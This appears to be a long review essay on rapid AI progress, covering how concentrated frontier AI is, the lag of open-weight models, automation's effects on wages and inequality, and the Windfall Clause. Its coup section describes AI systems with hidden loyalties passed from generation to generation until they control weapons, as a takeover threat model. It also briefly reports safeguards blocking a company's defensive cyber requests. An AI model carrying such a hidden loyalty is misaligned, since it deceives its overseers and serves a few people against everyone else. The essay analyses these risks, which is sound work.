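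Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The infinite values in the simpler models therefore come from treating the loop as continuous. Chan and colleagues' calculation would also have reached infinite efficiency, at about 19 months, if they had continued it past the tenfold speed-up at 17 months. They accept that physical limits rule this out, but the two dates are close enough to be a reason for caution about the last part of the calculation, where doublings take only weeks.

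Ord thinks progress is more likely to go through four phases. It is exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once generation times can't fall much further, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it slows as AI approaches some limit. An observer in the second phase would see doubling times shrink, as they would if progress were heading for an asymptote.

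Measurements during that phase could not show which path AI was on, because the difference depends on what happens later. Ord still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he thinks researchers should also track how long each cycle of the loop takes and how much shorter it could get. He doesn't consider a finite path safe, because if automation sped research up tenfold and no further, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

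## 2023 to 2026: how evenly frontier AI is spread among companies and states

A lead of a few months is worth more when AI is improving faster. Suppose a rival always reaches each level of ability four months after the leader. At today's pace, the rival is behind by four months' worth of progress. If the leader's progress becomes ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues calculate it might, the same four-month lag will leave the rival behind by what would take 40 months at today's pace.

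The result depends on when the rival speeds up. In the table, time starts when the leader speeds up, and each gap is given in months of progress at today's pace.

| When the rival also becomes ten times faster | Gap after four months | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 4 | 4 |
| Four months later | 40 | 40 |
| Never | 40 | 112 |

A rival that speeds up at the same time ends up only 12 calendar days behind. The larger gaps assume that the rival can't catch up by renting or copying the leader's models, spying on the leader or hiring its staff.

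*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a supporting estimate by Davidson, who gives a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A four-month lead would then be roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The estimate depends on the same uncertain returns to research as other models of AI speeding up AI research. A leader could also extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work.

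### Changes of leader

Since 2024, no model has stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

These figures measure each model's lead separately, so they make companies' leads look shorter than they were. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, but OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also treats any difference in score as a lead, however small. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro stayed ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, which is well within the margin of error.

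Few companies compete for first place. According to Davidson and colleagues, by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a hard set of science questions. The group just behind them has grown. In Epoch AI's data on the most expensive models, the researchers found four developers between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty since. They still expect the number of developers at the frontier to shrink, mainly because training costs are rising quickly.

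### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models give a better idea of what people outside the leading companies can use, because anyone with enough computing power can run them. To measure how far they lag behind closed models, Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025.

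This method favors open models. When Epoch AI required an open model to score higher than the closed model it was matched with, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 points. The index has risen 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate 8 points take a little over six months, so the stricter figure seems more realistic. If the index rose twice as fast, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 15 points.

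Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus more on public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. On short tasks, the best open model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The lag has probably shrunk since early 2025, but these results don't show that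 it is still shrinking.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so the gap between the two countries is similar to the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with an average of seven. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. The newsletter Interconnects attributes much of the difference between such estimates to the choice of tests. It also objects that both organisations run models in a simple setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

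The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. How it compared with the best American models depended heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten them in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Kimi K3 as far behind them in hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, the American models ran their own code on the target with about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 with none.

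The lag may also depend on how much Chinese companies can learn from American models. One way to do so is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people believe Chinese companies have relied on distillation, though several of the companies deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that better defences against distillation and stricter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies could together widen the lag to nine months.

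In December 2026, however, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on another index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures need not conflict, because Raschka counts the days since closed models had a similar score, and the best closed models may have improved a lot in three months.

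### The falling price of a fixed ability

Many users don't need the newest model, and matching an older one quickly gets cheaper. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls by two-thirds each year, while the cost of training a frontier model rises 2.5-fold. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today and the price of computing stays the same, a company could match it in two years for about $110 million, but a new frontier model would cost $6.25 billion. More companies could then afford to match today's best AI, even as fewer could afford to train a new frontier model.

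People disagree about how to measure the price of using a model. Companies charge by the token, so the price per token is easy to find. But a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them to finish a task, especially if it reasons at length. The price per task takes this into account, but it depends on which tasks the tester chooses. AISI published figures that allow a rough comparison of the two:

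| Open model, and the closed model compared with it | Price of 100 million tokens in a simulated attack | Price per short task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 | $46, and $85 | $6.12, and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19, and $85 | $0.28, and $12.50 |

Price per token can understate or overstate the saving per task. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper per token but 2.5 times cheaper per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper per token but 45 times cheaper per task.

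On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier, for roughly 2 percent of the price. That figure overstates how much cheaper the same ability had become, because AISI compared prices only on tasks that both models solved every time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse than Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack.

### Who owns the computing power

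A rival can quickly copy an idea or steal a model, but it needs chips to use either. Even a freely available model can be too large for most users to run on their own machines, as Kimi K3 is.

Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Higher spending doesn't prove that ownership has become more concentrated, because other companies and governments buy chips too. However, Epoch AI also found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage gives data centre owners more power to decide who can use AI and at what price.

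Davidson and colleagues think frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly, since building a model costs a great deal but serving another customer costs little. Governments could concentrate AI development further by merging private projects into one. A US congressional commission has called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

States can also limit one another's access to chips. After the US tightened its rules on renting chips, the developer of the GLM models reportedly delayed its releases, and DeepSeek has been moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. If AI progress became much faster, such a delay would leave a country much further behind, because replacing the missing chips could still take years.

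### Models that outsiders cannot use

Public rankings include only the models that companies choose to show. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2024 and released it that June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. Such delays are longer than the seven weeks a leader typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index, so the company that leads in public may not have the best model. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month delay would put the public behind the company's own staff by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

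Even after a model's release, some of its abilities may be available only to selected users. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group. According to the company's announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the safeguards on American models to measure their abilities, but those safeguards stay on in the public versions. An ordinary user may therefore get more help with hacking from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

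### How a small group could seize power

Bostrom argued that a large enough lead could give one project a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. Davidson and colleagues examine how a few people could use AI to take over their own country. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI and robots that could do all of these jobs would remove this check. They describe three dangers:

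- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive has AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation passes it on to its successor, until secretly loyal systems control military equipment.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and political strategy.

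Someone with exclusive access to frontier AI could hack into military robots or have AI design new weapons without human staff who might raise the alarm. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces couldn't intervene.

Davidson and colleagues think the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead, because nobody else could properly check its systems. But competition between companies doesn't remove the danger. As AI replaces a company's researchers, fewer people know what its models can do, and its executives could gain sole control of those models. Frequent changes in who has the most capable AI are therefore only partly reassuring.

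*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main challenges of rapid AI progress. It cites Davidson and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support. The takeover argument requires AI far more capable than today's, and the military versions also require armies to rely on robots. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

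Chan and colleagues share the concern about a takeover but mention several reasons why one might not happen. One is that if AI spreads widely, a would-be ruler's opponents will have similar tools. Davidson and colleagues accept that this would make a takeover hard, so the dispute is about whether AI would spread quickly enough. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, opponents who lagged by six months would be behind by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. They also couldn't distil a model whose owner never let them use it.

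Another reply is that AI may help defenders more than attackers in some fields. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work as fast as their software allows. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. New weapons also need experiments, materials and factories, so a lead in software might take years to produce a military lead. That delay would give opponents time to react, but only if they knew about the lead in software.

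### The dispute over open weights

Open weights let people use AI without depending on its developer. AISI points out that users can keep their data private and adapt a model to their own needs, and that the developer can't later change it or take it away. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price of using it towards the cost of computing.

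But the developer can't withdraw a dangerous model either. AISI warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, so the result is poor evidence of how the model would do against well-protected companies, but smaller organisations often have weak defences. AISI sees the lag of open models as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses first, though a lag of four to seven months would give them little time.

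Defenders without that access may need open models. When the AI company Hugging Face was hit by a cyberattack, it tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used an open GLM model instead, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese news site @IT. Wider access for trusted defenders would also have solved this problem, but someone would have to decide in advance whom to trust.

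The argument became political in July 2026, when the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Some had a commercial interest, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has long argued that open ones make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Critics reply that building a biological weapon is much harder in practice than attacking software, though this answers the concern about biological weapons better than the one about cyberattacks.

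Open weights also spread power less widely than the number of users suggests. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. That figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The most capable open models come almost entirely from a few Chinese developers, who could stop publishing them. Meta has already moved from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor.

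The Manhattan Institute proposes a compromise. American companies would get an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly release capable open-weight models that had passed independent safety tests. A delay before each release would give defenders time to prepare, but it would have to shrink as progress sped up.

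## 2019 to 2026: who gains income and who loses it

Who gains income from AI depends on whether it makes people's work more valuable or replaces it, and on who owns the machines. Cheap access to a good model doesn't guarantee a share of the income the model generates. An accountant who rents one can do more work, but so can every other accountant, and some clients will use the model directly.

### How output can rise while wages fall

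When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people to do it. The product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things. This raises demand for the tasks that still need people. The machine's owner receives income that used to go to workers as wages. Total wages can therefore go up or down.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. Suppose automation doubles a country's output from 100 to 200:

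| | Output | Labour share | Total wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After, if the share stays the same | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| After, if the share halves | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| After, if the share falls further | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

In the third row the country is twice as rich, but workers as a group have gained nothing. Some will have lost their jobs while others will have gotten raises. In the last row total wages fall by a third.

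Automation may have started to widen income gaps before modern AI. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) note that over the previous forty years, incomes in the lower half of the US distribution had stagnated, those at the top had risen sharply, and the labour share of income had fallen. They studied automation as a possible cause, using a model that includes income from wealth as well as wages, because a study of wages alone would miss most of what owners of capital gain.

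### Machines that do the same work as people

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, analysed the extreme case in which a machine can do exactly what a worker does:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is ordinary capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, a unit of either is equally useful to an employer, and both earn the same wage. If output is the square root of K × (H + M), for example, human and machine labour together earn half of output and capital earns the other half.

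| | Output | People's wages | Income from machine labour | Income from other capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 100 units of capital | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 300 machine workers join them | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Other capital then grows to 400 | 400 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The machine workers double output but halve human wages, because labour is now plentiful relative to capital. Korinek and Stiglitz show that each small addition of machine labour moves income from existing labour to the owners of capital, on top of what the new machine earns. Investors then build more factories and equipment, and in the last row wages buy as much as they did at the start, though human workers receive only an eighth of total income.

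This recovery is impossible if the other input is fixed in supply, as land is. Suppose K is 100 units of land and the number of machine workers rises to 9,900. Output rises tenfold, but people's wages fall from 50 to 5 while landowners' income rises from 50 to 500. Even workers whose wages don't fall could be worse off if the owners of machines bid up the price of housing.

### When the winners can compensate the losers

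In the second row of that table, people lose 25 and owners gain 125. The owners could repay the whole loss and still be 100 better off. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that everyone can gain from a new technology if markets work well and transferring money costs little. They consider it rational for workers who receive no transfer to resist the technology, as the Luddites did when machines entered the English textile industry.

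They also argue that such transfers need not interfere with a free market. If people could buy insurance before knowing whether they would become workers or innovators, most would insure themselves against AI making their skills worthless. The winners would then owe the losers money under a contract. In practice nobody can buy this insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented yet, so redistribution takes its place.

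Compensation can fail if the taxes that fund it discourage so much work or investment that workers still end up worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz think this is less likely when governments tax windfalls, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land and taxing existing machines doesn't change the fact that they were built. But officials would have to separate old capital from new, and investors who expected another "one-time" tax might build less.

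In a more worrying case, markets work so badly that an invention hurts nearly everyone. Their example is farming before the Great Depression. Better methods made food so cheap that farmers' incomes collapsed. Many farmers couldn't borrow enough to move to a city and retrain. They also stopped buying the goods that city workers made, so those workers suffered too.

Korinek and Stiglitz mostly set politics aside, but they give one reason compensation might become harder to get. During industrialisation, factory owners benefited from public schools because they needed educated workers. Owners of sufficiently capable machines would not have that reason to support public spending.

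### Trammell and Patel's argument for ever-growing inequality

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI and robots can do all the work.

Trammell and Patel argue that, until now, workers and capital have needed each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Saving by the rich therefore raises wages and limits inequality. This means the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure applied earlier to researchers and computing power, has been below 1. They cite a review of 77 studies that supports this for the US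 economy.

If robots can do the work of people, returns to capital no longer fall as capital accumulates, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. Wealth is distributed far less equally than income. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation.

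Full automation alone would make society very unequal, but it would not make inequality grow forever. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. For inequality to keep growing, the rich must also save more or invest better. Suppose one family is ten times as rich as another, and its wealth grows by 10 percent a year while the other's grows by 8 percent. The richer family will be 25 times as rich as the other after 50 years and 63 times after a century.

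The rich may well keep earning higher returns, because the fastest-growing companies often sell shares only to large investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. But AI could make it easier to pool small savings and invest them just as well. Trammell and Patel accept this but doubt the gap in returns would disappear.

### Objections to the argument

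Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. He also complains that the essay conflates separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, whether investors earn different returns and who really pays a tax. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, similarly complains that economic debates on AI often depend on unstated key assumptions.

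The labour share might stay above zero because people want some things done by other people. In an interview with the Complexity Science Hub, Korinek mentions caregiving, artistic performance and positions of moral authority as possible examples, though he expects even these to become less important. Suppose output rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, and people still spend a tenth of their income on human services. Total wages would then be 100, compared with 60 at the start of the first example. Wages can therefore rise even if the labour share is tiny, although the gap between workers and owners would be enormous.

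The technology writer Ben Thompson doubts that today's property laws would survive in a world where AI does everything, and thinks it contradictory to assume both (Slashdot, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*). His objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast about who will own what a century from now, but new owners might not share the income any more widely.

Thompson also points out that people found valuable new work after machines replaced most farm labour. But those people could do many things that tractors couldn't, whereas Trammell and Patel describe machines that can do the new jobs too. If some essential work still needs people, Trammell and Patel's own argument implies that wages could rise sharply and the labour share could even increase. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether automation will ever be complete.

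### Why the speed of automation matters

In the example with 300 machine workers, wages recovered once investors had built enough other capital. If the recovery took two years, most people could live on savings or public support. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting it could take decades, in which case many people would spend most of their careers on lower wages.

The speed of job loss also matters for retraining. Suppose people who lose their jobs to AI need two years to learn new skills and find work. If 1 percent of the workforce loses its jobs this way each year, about 2 percent will be retraining or looking for work at any time. If 10 percent do, the share is about 20 percent, even though everyone eventually finds a job. Very fast progress could be worse still, because AI might learn the new occupation before the workers do.

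Wages don't always fall quickly enough to keep people employed. Workers who think a pay cut is unfair may put in less effort, so an employer may prefer to keep pay high and hire fewer people. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to prolong unemployment if workers' ideas of a fair wage change slowly.

Tax systems also have less time to adapt when returns on capital are high. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who holds equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns. When one country raises its tax, the investor reinvests only in the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the second country takes about a decade to have twice as much of the capital as the first. At 100 percent, which they consider possible in an automated economy, it takes a year at most. If governments needed several years to negotiate a common tax, much of the capital might move before they agreed.

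### The Stanford study of young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at the same group of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups, ranked by how much of the work a language model could help with.

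They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and it grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. That put the exposed occupations 19 percent behind the rest (89 against 110, if both started at 100), compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

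The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave their jobs or get fired more often than before. Base pay has hardly changed, though the records exclude bonuses and shares. Overall employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to the model. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This fits the idea that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained through experience.

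Several of their own checks weaken the case that AI is responsible. The gap between young workers in the most and least exposed groups is 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9. It is unclear which figure is better. Universities teach the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces well, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. But graduates may also have had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

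Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed early in the pandemic. Young workers' relative employment in them rose about 13 points and then fell about 30. Of that fall, 13 points reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took relative employment well below its level before the boom.

The size of the gap outside these firms is uncertain too. In a large national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, and zero was within the margin of error. In the payroll records, it was 13 points for the same period. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

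### Interest rates and remote work

Google economists blamed higher interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and that adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates fell. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how later rate increases affected office work.

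Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They argue that working from home makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced people.

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler considered AI exposure and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* adds that the decline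 in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. Lambert and Schindler identify junior workers by their résumés and job titles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. The payroll study also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, including bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the 19 percent gap probably overstates AI's effect.

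Studies of people who use AI have found less change. Lambert and Schindler describe Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. That was too early to capture the effects of AI agents that can work on their own for hours. The studies so far cover AI used as a tool, so they can't test what Trammell and Patel predict for an economy without human workers.

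### More code, but fewer extra products

Software development is an early example of AI speeding up only part of a job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of AI use and activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare developers who adopted AI with similar ones who had not. Their data covered more than 100,000 developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

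The amount of finished software increased much less. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI tools started 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the increase in releases was 20 percent in an earlier version of the paper. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Some of the new apps may have taken users from older ones.

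They attribute the difference to work that still needs people, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. With this value in the equal-weight formula used earlier for research effort, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by only about 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26 percent.

For now, this looks more like Trammell and Patel's account of the past than their account of the future. If reviewing and releasing code is the bottleneck, that work should become more valuable. But a developer whose main skill is writing routine code could still lose out, and the bottleneck would disappear if AI learned to review and release code too.

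### Gaps between countries

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the poorest countries' large supply of underused labour, which becomes much more productive when a country imports modern equipment and methods. If machines could do all the work, a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Each country's relative income would then depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start.

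Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil rather than their workers. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Foreign ownership also makes it harder to compensate workers. Suppose a company in a poor country pays its clerks 100 and replaces them with a foreign AI service that costs 20. The company gains 80 and the clerks lose 100, so even if the government taxed away all 80, it couldn't fully repay them. If the provider were local, its 20 would stay in the country and could make up the difference. The country can still gain overall if the clerks find other work worth more than 20, which is why the loss of alternative jobs matters so much in Trammell and Patel's argument. Ownership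 is already concentrated worldwide. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, cites an estimate that the richest 0.001 percent of people own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity.

A country with few office jobs has less to lose from today's AI, but it also has fewer workplaces where AI can immediately raise output. People need electricity, an internet connection and some training to benefit from AI. Korinek warns of an "intelligence divide" between regions with access to the most advanced models and regions without it. He thinks even Europe could end up without access because of its own rules.

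He also sees ways for AI to narrow the gap. AI tools have so far helped less skilled and less experienced workers more than experts, and they could bring good medical advice and tutoring to places with few doctors and teachers. Poorer countries could benefit without building their own frontier models, especially if cheap open-weight models remain available.

Some evidence suggests that AI use is spreading. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million changes by 160,000 GitHub developers. AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions in the US, a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. But the estimated gain in output was only 3.6 percent. Programmers also already have computers and internet access, so they are a poor guide to how quickly farmers or nurses will benefit.

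The case that poorer countries could catch up is strongest while AI still needs people to work with it, because a cheap tool can then make a large workforce more productive. If AI later replaced those workers, these countries would need to own some of the machines to share in the gains. Slower AI progress would give them more time to earn and save enough to buy the machines.

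## 2020 to 2026: proposals for sharing the gains

If most of the income from AI goes to the owners of machines, people who own little will share in it only if someone pays them or gives them a stake. Researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed both. The best-known early plan relied on donations from profits, but most recent plans would transfer shares in the companies.

### The Windfall Clause

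In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that they could come only from a fundamental, economically transformative advance in AI. The money could retrain people who lost their jobs, or pay them for useful work that has no market, such as community service. O'Keefe and colleagues also hoped that people with a financial cushion would be less likely to support drastic political responses to a sudden economic change.

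The schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The thresholds are shares of world output, so they rise as the world economy grows.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of this slice that the company donates | The slice in dollars, if world output is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | up to $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
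| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | above $10 trillion |

In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $24 billion on the second slice and $464 billion on the third, so it donates $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Because it keeps at least half of any extra profit, it still has a reason to earn more.

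The thresholds are very high. With world output at $100 trillion, a company that earned $1 trillion a year would owe only $9 billion. The clause would raise a lot of money if one company pulled far ahead, but very little if many companies shared the same profits. Ten companies that each earned 1 percent of world output would together donate 0.09 percent of it, while a single company that earned 10 percent would donate 1.8 percent, or 20 times as much. A dominant company would therefore have a reason to split itself up on paper, unless the contract counted all the parts together.

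### The case for promising early

A company can promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars at a low expected cost if it is unlikely ever to owe the money. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance, which they called optimistic, of earning enough profit by 2060 to trigger such a promise, and that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever. They valued that obligation at about $65 billion in 2019, or $649 million after allowing for the 99 percent chance that it would never apply. The lower figure was about 60 percent more than the cash given away in 2015 by Gilead Sciences, that year's largest corporate donor.

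These figures seem too low. At the paper's 10 percent discount rate, the obligation would be worth roughly $100 billion, and the promise would cost about $1 billion, two and a half times Gilead's donations. A large technology company could still afford that.

The low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend legally. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, but courts give them wide discretion and judge a decision by what they knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made over $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

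Both arguments weaken as large profits become more likely. If a company had a 20 percent chance of earning the same profits in only 20 years, the promise would cost about $145 billion today. Shareholders would have much more reason to object, and directors would find it harder to describe the promise as ordinary corporate giving. The cheapest time for the leading AI companies to make such a promise has probably passed.

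### Enforcement, and the case for a tax instead

O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would exploit loopholes, use accounting to make their profits look smaller, or refuse to pay. They thought that careful drafting and monitoring could deal with some of this, but that the clause probably couldn't stop a company that deliberately broke its commitments.

A company could also owe nothing without cheating, because one that keeps reinvesting everything can become enormously valuable and powerful before it reports a large profit. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in tens of billions of dollars in revenue and spent hundreds of billions of investors' money on computers and energy.

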